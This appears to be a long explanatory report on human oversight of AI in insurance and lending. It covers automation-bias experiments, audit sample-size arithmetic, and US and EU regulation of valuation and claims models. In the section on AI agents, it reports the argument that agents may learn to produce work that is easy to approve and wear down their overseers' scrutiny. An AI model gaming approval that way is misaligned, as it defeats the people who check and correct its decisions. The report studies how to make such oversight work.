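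The students caught most of the system's mistakes, though they accepted some that unaided students would have avoided. They had up to ten minutes per case and a checklist, whereas the court's attorneys have about four minutes. In a sample of 92 requests, the court had granted every one, including six that the researchers found it should have rejected outright. No AI was involved in those decisions, so human review can become routine approval even without AI.

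AI-drafted letters may be harder to check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. They missed omissions about as often as false statements.

### Radiologists with right and wrong advice

Few experiments have studied adjusters who judge photographs with machine advice, so the best evidence comes from radiology. That evidence may not transfer well, because radiologists train for years on standardised images, while adjusters work from whatever photographs drivers send.

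The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings, right suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
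| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The closest match to a test of VLM advice is an experiment in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. Some radiologists had no help, and the others saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher among those who saw step-by-step reasoning than among those without help. It was 5.0 points higher with a diagnosis and little or no explanation, and 2.5 points higher with a list of five possible diagnoses, but either of these smaller gains could be due to chance.

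When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time if they saw a single diagnosis or step-by-step reasoning. When they saw a list of possible diagnoses, they gave its wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. These rates are based on only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format. The reasoning format also had an unfair advantage because its diagnoses were right more often. On cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong, the reasoning format brought no significant benefit.

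A reviewer who gives the same wrong answer as the model might have been wrong without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compares pathologists' diagnoses with and without AI. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of those. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the diagnosis changed from right to wrong. Those 12 are 0.2% of all readings but 10% of those where the model was wrong, and the 10% figure is the better measure of automation bias.

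False findings particularly concern insurers because vision-language models report damage that isn't there. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested how false AI findings affect human readers, using nine readers and 20 brain scans. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan clear 63.3% of the time without the AI and 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time either way. Each figure comes from only 30 readings.

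Reviewers can also judge an image correctly and still follow the AI's wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists received incorrect risk estimates for breast images. Of those who categorised the image correctly, 19.4% changed the patient's treatment plan to match the AI's estimate. An adjuster could similarly see that a door is intact but approve its replacement because the AI recommended it.

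Other studies found a weaker bias or the opposite one. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials and US military cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that radiologists were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion from an AI than one from a colleague. A 2025 review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs. Results from online workers may therefore exaggerate the problem for experienced adjusters.

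### Valuers who have already seen a price

Property valuers are open to a related bias called anchoring, in which a number seen first pulls later estimates towards it. Kazak, Zarębska and colleagues (2026), in *The anchoring effect in real estate decisions*, sent 170 Polish property professionals, 77 of them licensed valuers, a short description of the same flat, ending with a proposed price of either 139,000 or 295,000 zloty. Five experts who had seen no price valued the flat at 217,000 zloty on average.

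Those who saw the low price gave an average estimate of 195,882 zloty, and those who saw the high one gave 267,508. The share of the difference between the two prices that passed into the estimates was:

(267,508 − 195,882) ÷ (295,000 − 139,000) = 46%

Experience made no detectable difference to accuracy. The description didn't give the flat's location, so the professionals had less information than in a normal valuation, and nobody told them that the price came from a machine. An automated valuation model's estimate at the top of a file could still have a similar effect.

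A good machine estimate can help reviewers. In *(De)Noise* (2024), a large experiment on house prices, people who received machine advice revised their estimates more often and became more accurate. But an appraiser would probably also move towards an estimate that is 8% too high because of a wrong condition grade.

Milliman's *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud* reports one industry test in which even experienced adjusters were no better than chance at recognising AI-manipulated photographs of damage. Showing them the original file doesn't help much if that file is forged.

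### Judging the evidence before seeing the advice

An insurer could ask adjusters to record their own view before they see the model's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, people who did this with X-rays became 13.4 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 4.8 points less accurate when it was wrong. Among students, accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong.

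Berger, Analytis and colleagues (*Beyond AI advice*, 2026) studied a stricter arrangement in which the first person never sees the AI's answer. If the person and the AI agree, the decision stands. Otherwise, a second person decides. Using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including ones on skin cancer and fake videos, they calculated that this arrangement would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. It would need a second person in 22% to 49% of cases.

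The gain came from people's reluctance to change their first judgement. When the AI correctly disagreed with someone's first judgement, that person adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent second person sided with the AI 71% of the time. But this reluctance also protects against bad advice. The independent arrangement was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary advice on cases where the AI was right, and 11.9 points less accurate on cases where it was wrong.

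The AI was right 77% of the time in these datasets. If both gaps stayed the same, ordinary advice would become the better choice once the AI was right less than about 53% of the time:

11.9 ÷ (11.9 + 10.4) = 0.53

A bank that sends its clerks only the values the model is unsure about could easily fall below that level. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions where it had low confidence. Showing people its top two answers helped when it was right but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 questions it got wrong.

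Independent reading should work better for invoice totals than these results suggest. When there are only two possible answers, a person and a model that are both wrong always agree. There are many ways to misread a smudged total, so they would be less likely to arrive at the same wrong number, unless both mistook the subtotal for the total.

### How many errors a review can stop

A reviewer can only stop the errors she receives. Suppose a bank's selection method sends 40% of all errors to review, and reviewers miss 30% of the errors shown to them:

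share of errors stopped = 0.40 × (1 − 0.30) = 28%

Of 1,000 errors, 400 reach a reviewer. Reviewers stop 280 of these and approve 120. Nobody looks at the other 600, so 720 errors take effect. Perfect reviewers would raise the share of errors stopped from 28% to only 40%. If the bank instead sent 80% of errors to review and reviewers still missed 30% of them, it would stop 56%.

The miss rate might rise, because the same staff would have less time for each file. Sending reviewers twice as many errors would still be an improvement unless they began to miss more than 65% of them. The type of error matters too. If all the errors were like the rule errors in the emissions test, where people caught 31%, the original arrangement would stop only about 12% of them.

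*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar chain for American food benefits. It assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors flagged, so 64% of detectable errors are corrected. If either rate falls to 60%, reviewing only flagged cases meets the error target in 17 jurisdictions. Adding ordinary review, which also finds errors in unflagged cases, raises that to 24 or 25. An insurer could similarly have adjusters check a random sample of the claims its software approves.

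A bank that records only whether someone looked at a file can't tell how many errors its reviewers miss. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends counting the errors reviewers corrected, the errors they accepted, the correct values they changed unnecessarily and the unclear cases they passed on. Accepted errors are the hardest to count because they look like normal approvals until someone checks the file again.

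### A trial with 106,000 women

A Swedish trial shows that people and AI can be tested together on a large scale. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI was used to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and to help them detect suspicious areas.

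| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The last difference was not statistically significant, but the trial ruled out a rate more than 20% higher with AI. The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

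The AI was a specialised image system for mammograms. It didn't have to reconcile images with a written account or explain a policy, so its success is weak evidence that a vision-language model with those tasks would succeed. The trial also compared whole screening procedures, so its results don't show how often radiologists accepted the AI's mistakes.

Insurers could copy the trial's design by randomly assigning claims to two kinds of review and following them up. In the trial, cancers that appeared later revealed some of what the radiologists had missed. Missed car damage can similarly be found when a garage takes the car apart, but a wrongly refused claim may never come to light, so the insurer would have to re-examine a random sample of refusals.

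### Whether AI agents push people out of oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent that handles a whole insurance claim takes more steps than an adjuster can follow, and it prompts her for approval so often that she stops reading closely. Because she rarely settles a claim herself, she gradually loses the skill to notice a bad decision. If developers then treat her quick approvals as a sign of success, later versions of the agent may learn to produce work that is easy to approve.

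The experiments support part of this argument. People accept wrong suggestions, and in two of the radiology studies the least experienced were the most vulnerable. If new adjusters only approve a model's work, they may never gain the experience that protects their senior colleagues. The concern is practical because TechSpot reports that automation handles about 55% of claims at the insurer Lemonade and that employment in the American claims-adjusting sector fell 21% in the year to May 2026.

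The evidence for a decline over time is weaker, because short experiments can't measure skill loss over months. In the emissions test, three correct suggestions at the start didn't make people less careful afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of 560 AI-supported pathology assessments. Time pressure didn't change that rate, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

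Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations would not be enough, because tired people don't read them closely and a wrong explanation can mislead. The court experiment partly counters this, since students became both faster and more accurate when explanations pointed to passages they could check. An adjuster asked to judge whether a fluent paragraph sounds convincing has no such passages to check.

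Their remedies include having reviewers record their own view first, do some work without AI, rotate between tasks and have no stake in an approval. They also suggest planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them. An insurer could use these errors to estimate its miss rate directly, although Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring can become workplace surveillance.

### Case review, system monitoring and compliance

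Some errors are better fixed by someone other than the adjuster. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person checks one decision and can change it before it does harm. In systemic oversight, someone looks for patterns across many decisions and can change the model or the way people work with it. In compliance oversight, someone enforces regulations and contracts, including any legal duty to offer human review.

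In the example of the mistaken rust finding, the adjuster would correct one driver's claim. An analyst might notice that rust findings had tripled since the last model update and have the old version restored. A compliance officer could suspend automatic refusals based on rust until someone had reviewed the earlier refusals.

The emissions test supports this division of work. Most reviewers missed the rule errors, so correcting the rule once in the software would probably do more good than asking thousands of reviewers to remember it. But the layers aren't independent. If the analyst estimates the error rate from the adjusters' corrections, she sees only 280 of every 1,000 errors in the workload example. The number of corrections can also fall because the adjusters are tired, which would look like an improvement in the model. Planted errors and random rechecks would help her distinguish fatigue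 from real improvement.

Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, but didn't measure whether it reduced errors. The hiring exercise exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave a decision to the other. The same could happen at an insurer if the adjuster assumes the analyst has tested the model, while the analyst assumes the adjuster has looked at the photographs.

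## Legal duties and audits

American mortgage lenders must use random samples to test the software that values homes. Insurers that use a vision-language model (VLM) to assess car damage mostly have general duties, such as keeping a written policy on AI. The European Union's AI Act doesn't list motor or property insurance claims as high-risk. An audit needs about 3,000 random cases without a single error to support the claim that a model's error rate is below 0.1%.

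### The US rule for home valuation software

Six US agencies wrote the quality-control rule for automated valuation models (AVMs) and explained their choices in the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). The rule took effect on 1 October 2025, according to Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators And Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025). In February 2025, a congressman introduced a resolution to cancel the Federal Reserve's version, but the unofficial site congress.wiki shows no progress since the resolution went to a committee.

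A lender that uses an AVM to decide on a mortgage for someone's main home must have policies and controls designed to:

1. make the estimates highly reliable
2. guard against manipulated data
3. try to avoid conflicts of interest
4. require tests and reviews of random samples
5. comply with nondiscrimination laws

Congress set the first four standards and the agencies added the fifth. The rule also covers changes to existing loans, such as a cut to a home equity credit line.

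The fourth standard comes closest to a compulsory audit, but it doesn't give a sample size, a schedule or an acceptable error. The agencies left these out deliberately, arguing that detailed rules would soon be out of date and that a small credit union and a large bank need different controls. Nothing in the five standards clearly prevents a lender from using 50 loans a year as its random sample.

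A lender remains responsible for an automated valuation model (AVM) that it buys from another company. But when Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac uses its own AVM to waive an appraisal, Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac is responsible, because it uses the AVM to make the decision.

### Whether the rule covers photo-scoring tools

The rule defines an AVM as a computer model that a lender, or a company that packages mortgages for investors, uses to determine the value of a mortgaged home. A tool that grades a home's condition from photographs, for example as C4, doesn't determine a value by itself. One commenter asked the agencies to list an AVM's components in the definition, but they declined because the statute doesn't list them. Whether the rule covers a photo tool therefore seems to depend on how the lender uses it. The table gives a likely reading.

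| Use | Does the rule apply? |
|---|---|
| A VLM estimates the value, and the lender uses the estimate to approve a loan | Yes |
| A photo tool supplies a condition grade to an AVM that the lender uses to approve a loan | Yes to the AVM, and so indirectly to the grade |
| A licensed appraiser consults an AVM while preparing an appraisal | No |
| An AVM checks an appraisal that someone has already completed | No |
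| A lender tracks the value of homes it has already lent against | No |

The second case is probably the most common. In the earlier example, dark photographs led a model to grade a house one step too low, which cut the estimate by 8%. A lender that tested its AVM with appraisers' grades but ran it with grades from photographs would miss this error, so it should test the AVM and the grading model together.

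Appraisers are exempt on the assumption that they reach their own conclusions. A few commenters wanted the agencies to remove the exemption, and the anchoring experiment with Polish valuers gives some support for doing so.

### Bank guidance that leaves out generative AI

The agencies justified the rule's lack of detail partly by pointing to existing guidance on testing models, which three of them replaced in April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, explains that the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks also face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow it.

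If an American bank used a system like OCBC's invoice reader, the guidance would probably cover the LightGBM model that scores each field, but it would not cover the VLM that reads the invoice. The LightGBM model probably falls within the guidance because it uses statistics to turn data into estimates.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that generative AI still falls under banks' general duty to manage risk. A VLM that estimates home values for loans must also meet the AVM rule's five standards. But the lender has no official advice on how to test it. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that banks have to work out the controls themselves. The agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI, including generative AI.

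### The insurance regulators' bulletin and examination tool

Each American state regulates its own insurers. The state regulators' association, the NAIC, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023, and about half the states have issued it. Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written programme for governing, testing and documenting its AI systems, including those it buys and those it uses for claims. The bulletin also states that decisions made with AI must still comply with existing laws, such as those against unfair claims practices. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include VLMs, but the bulletin sets no accuracy threshold.

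The regulators have since been developing a questionnaire to find out what insurers actually do. Twelve states began testing it on 2 March 2026, according to Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* (2026). The August minutes in NAIC (2026) call it the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement and set out a plan to finish the pilot in September, hold two rounds of public comment and adopt a final version at the association's Fall National Meeting. States can add or change questions, and some have used it in examinations they had already planned.

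Shadow AI Watch, a small website, lists four parts: how much AI an insurer uses, how it governs that use, details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind them. The law firm Foley & Lardner advises insurers to treat a request to join the pilot as an early examination, because their answers may affect what regulators look at later.

A trade group for life insurers wanted the tool to exclude algorithms that don't make decisions on their own. The regulators refused because such systems still influence decisions, according to minutes in NAIC (2026). The exclusion would have covered most of the VLMs described here, which draft a finding for a person to approve.

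At the August meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' finances, said that to demonstrate real oversight, an insurer should be able to show a case in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. It should also show that it retests a system when the vendor updates it. He called a monitoring dashboard that never leads to a change weak evidence. When he asks insurers about governance, they most consistently answer that a human is in the loop, but he has seen little documentation to support this.

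### Laws that reserve denials for a person

Some states require a person to make certain health insurance denials. Since January 2025, California's Senate Bill 1120 has allowed only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to decide that treatment isn't medically necessary. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 requires a medical director to review such denials individually and use independent judgement.

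Both laws concern health insurance, so neither covers a driver whose motor claim is refused. They may also not cover some of a VLM's errors in health claims. If a model misreads the date of a hospital visit and the insurer refuses the claim because the policy appears to have lapsed, the refusal involves no medical judgement.

More such laws may follow. Levy (2026), in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations*, reports that states are increasingly regulating AI although the president has warned them not to. But naming a person as the decision-maker doesn't ensure that she checks anything. In the sample of debt cases described earlier, the court granted every request, including six that it should have rejected.

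### Insurance and credit under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI. The two relevant here are evaluating a person's creditworthiness, except to detect financial fraud, and assessing risk or setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Motor and home insurance aren't on the list. Settling a claim isn't either, even in health insurance, because the insurance entry covers only risk assessment and pricing.

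A VLM that values a house isn't evaluating a person, so a valuation alone probably falls outside the Act's credit entry. A VLM that reads payslips to help calculate a credit score is harder to classify. The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and its recitals give the example of turning unstructured data into structured data. Field extraction fits that example well, but the exemption doesn't apply if the system profiles people.

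High-risk systems need event logs, human oversight and accuracy tests, among other things. The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and member states provisionally agreed to postpone the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

### Indirect duties

Other laws apply to VLMs without mentioning them. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions made solely by software when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An insurer that automatically refuses a large claim would normally have to let the customer contest the decision and have a person review it.

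American lenders must generally give applicants for a first mortgage on a home a copy of any written valuation. The copy need not explain how the automated valuation model (AVM) works, but an applicant might notice that the floor area is wrong. California insurers will have to assess how AI could affect their finances, according to Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026). An insurer could meet that duty without checking whether any particular customer was paid correctly.

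### What an audit without errors can show

Suppose an auditor checks n randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

An auditor needs to check about 3,000 claims, and find no errors, to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.1%. The earlier figure of 2,300 for invoice fields was for 90% confidence. Each error the auditor finds raises the number required.

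| Errors found | Upper limit with 3,000 cases | Cases needed for a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 4,700 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 6,300 |
| 5 | 0.35% | 10,500 |

A system with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would still fail this test 78% of the time, because a sample of 3,000 would contain at least one error. The auditor should choose a larger sample in advance, because adding cases until the result passes would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

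The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If she misses 30% of them, finding no errors in 3,000 cases supports an upper limit on the error rate of only 3 ÷ (0.7 × 3,000) = 0.14%, and she would need about 4,300 cases to reach 0.1%. The cases must also be independent, which they aren't if many come from the same badly scanned file.

Some decisions have no clear right answer. Teikari and colleagues point out that appraisers often disagree about a home's condition grade. An auditor therefore can't establish that a model's grades are wrong less than 0.1% of the time by comparing them with one appraiser's grades. The auditor could instead count how often the automated valuation model's estimate differed from the sale price by more than some threshold, such as 10%.

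Audits need blur tests, removal tests and counterfactual pairs to check whether a model used the photograph and whether it reached the right payout for the right reasons, because even a reliable error rate doesn't show either.

### Separate groups and document types

A model's error rate can be low overall but high in a small group. Suppose 5% of an insurer's claims include handwritten invoices. A random sample of 3,000 claims would contain about 150 such claims. If the model gets all 150 right, the upper limit on its error rate for that group is 3 ÷ 150 = 2%, which is 20 times the overall limit.

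To support a limit of 0.1% for handwritten invoices, the auditor needs 3,000 of them. If she samples from all claims, she has to check about 60,000 to get that many. Sampling at random from the handwritten invoices alone would avoid most of that work.

If an insurer wants separate results for, say, five document types in each of four regions, the auditor needs 3,000 cases for each of the 20 combinations, or 60,000 in total. Each limit would have up to a 5% chance of being too low, so about one of the 20 could be wrong. To be 95% confident in all 20 limits at once, the auditor would need about 6,000 cases for each, or 120,000 in total.

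A small lender can't do this. If it uses an AVM for 200 loans a year and finds no errors, the model's error rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

### The Verification Tax

An insurer that uses a model's confidence to decide which claims to approve automatically also has to check its calibration, which can take far more cases than checking its error rate. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, a paper from April, studies how precisely anyone can measure a model's calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy. The main theorem gives the uncertainty that remains even with the best possible method, in the worst case that the assumptions allow:

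uncertainty ≈ (L × ε ÷ m)^(1/3)

- ε is the model's error rate.
- m is the number of randomly chosen cases with known right answers.
- L limits how sharply the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as the stated confidence changes.

The theorem assumes that the gap changes smoothly, within the limit set by L, and that most of the model's confidence scores are close to its average accuracy. Its lower bound also includes a logarithmic factor, so the formula is slightly less exact than the abstract suggests. The figures below take L as 1 and ignore constants, so they give only the rough scale.

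| Error rate | Uncertainty with 3,000 cases | Cases needed to make the uncertainty as small as the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.6 points | 400 |
| 1% | 1.5 points | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.7 points | 1,000,000 |

As a model improves, its error rate shrinks faster than the uncertainty in estimates of its calibration error. An insurer that checks 3,000 cases and finds no errors can support a claim that the error rate is below 0.1%, but its estimate of the calibration error could still be off by about seven times that rate. This makes it hard to show that answers the model scores at 99.9% are correct 99.9% of the time.

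Wang also finds that miscalibration about as large as the error rate becomes undetectable when the number of cases (m) times the error rate (ε) falls below roughly 1. At an error rate of 0.1%, this threshold is about 1,000 cases, in which an auditor would expect one error. An auditor can learn little about how common errors are from a sample too small to contain any, which is also the reason for the 3/n rule.

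The problem is worse without right answers to compare with. Wang proves that no method based only on a model's own outputs can guarantee a useful estimate of its calibration error, and extends this result to methods that use another model as a judge. The extension seems too strong for invoices, because a second model that reads the printed total correctly in effect supplies the right answer. But the insurer can't know how often the second model reads correctly until a person checks some of its readings against the page.

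In an example based on the AI Act, Wang calculates that certifying calibration for ten groups, the smallest making up 5% of people, would take 1.25 million labelled cases. This figure may be too high. The formula multiplies the cases needed for the smallest group by ten, although one random sample can serve all the groups. Without that step, the total is 125,000, and sampling each group separately would reduce it to about 62,500. Wang chose the level of precision in the example, and the Act doesn't require it.

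An auditor can review fewer cases by choosing them according to the model's confidence. At an error rate of 5%, Wang's formula for this method gives an uncertainty of about 0.4 points with 3,000 cases, compared with 2.6 points for random cases. A lender subject to the AVM rule would still need its random sample, but it could add a targeted one.

Audits also go out of date. Wang estimates how long one stays valid by dividing the largest acceptable change in calibration error by the rate at which the error drifts. If an insurer can accept a change of 2 points and the error drifts by 0.5 points a month, the audit is valid for four months. A vendor's update can change the model suddenly, so the insurer should retest it before the new version handles claims. A full audit of 3,000 cases after every update may be impractical, but rerunning a fixed set of old claims would show where the answers have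 changed.

### A record that lets an outsider reconstruct a decision

An audit depends on the records the insurer has kept. If a model misreads a garage's estimate and the driver who scraped a pillar receives $940 instead of $1,440, a record like the one in the table would let someone outside the company find the mistake.

| Item | What the record holds | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
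| Original files | The photographs and estimate as she sent them, and the smaller copies that the model received | Whether $1,840 was legible before and after shrinking |
| Model version | The exact version and settings, and those of any other software involved | Which other claims the same version handled |
| Prompt | The full instructions and the order of the files | Whether the prompt allowed the model to report an unreadable figure |
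| Output | A total of $1,340, with its confidence score and location on the page | Where the wrong figure entered |
| Reviewer's change | "None", with her name, the time she spent and the material she saw | Whether she had the estimate in front of her |
| Outcome | A payment of $940, the policy terms that day and any later correction | Whether the payment follows from the terms |

The outsider can open the estimate, read $1,840 and recalculate the payment. She doesn't need to rerun the model, which may be impossible if the vendor has withdrawn that version. Even the same version can give a different answer on a second run.

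The record can also include the evidence the model gives for each value. Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, built a text-only system that extracts facts from injury claims and must cite the source document for each one. It can answer "unknown" to some questions, and it checks that related figures agree. They tested it on artificial claims and acknowledge that it can still produce coherent but incorrect values. An auditor can use the citation to find the relevant document, but the model's explanation doesn't prove how it reached its answer.

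Keeping every file puts privacy at risk, particularly for medical records. The AI Act requires companies that use high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but many insurance disputes last longer. An insurer could delete most files once the deadline for a challenge has passed and keep a random sample, with names removed, for later audits.

### The case for lighter duties

Lenders' main objection to the AVM rule was its cost to small institutions. In comments summarised in the Federal Register, some argued that community banks and credit unions lack the staff, data and bargaining power to test a vendor's model for discrimination. If testing were too expensive, these institutions might return to ordinary appraisals, which cost more and take longer. Borrowers in rural areas, or those already struggling to repay, could then face higher costs, even though the rule was meant to protect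 them.

Some commenters also pointed out that an AVM isn't given the applicant's race and could be fairer than an appraiser. The agencies accepted that AVMs might reduce human bias, but replied that the data behind a model can also be biased. One AVM can value a very large number of homes, so its errors can do more widespread harm than any single appraiser's.

Insurers' trade groups have also heavily criticised the regulators' questionnaire (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*).

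Small lenders are partly right, because a bank with 200 loans a year has too few cases to establish a low error rate. Some commenters proposed an independent body to test automated valuation models (AVMs), and the agencies allow lenders to use one as long as they remain responsible for the result. If 100 small lenders each contributed 30 random cases, they would have the 3,000 that none of them could collect alone. This pooled test would cover the model they share, but each lender would still have to check a few of its own files for local problems, such as photographs that its software shrinks too much.

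The case for exempting companies from keeping records is weaker. Most of the items in the driver's record already exist as files when the insurer makes the decision, so the main drawbacks are storage expenses and privacy risks. Human checking is the expensive part of an audit. Checking 3,000 claims at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, which an insurer that settles a million claims a year could afford but which is far too much for one that settles 2,000.
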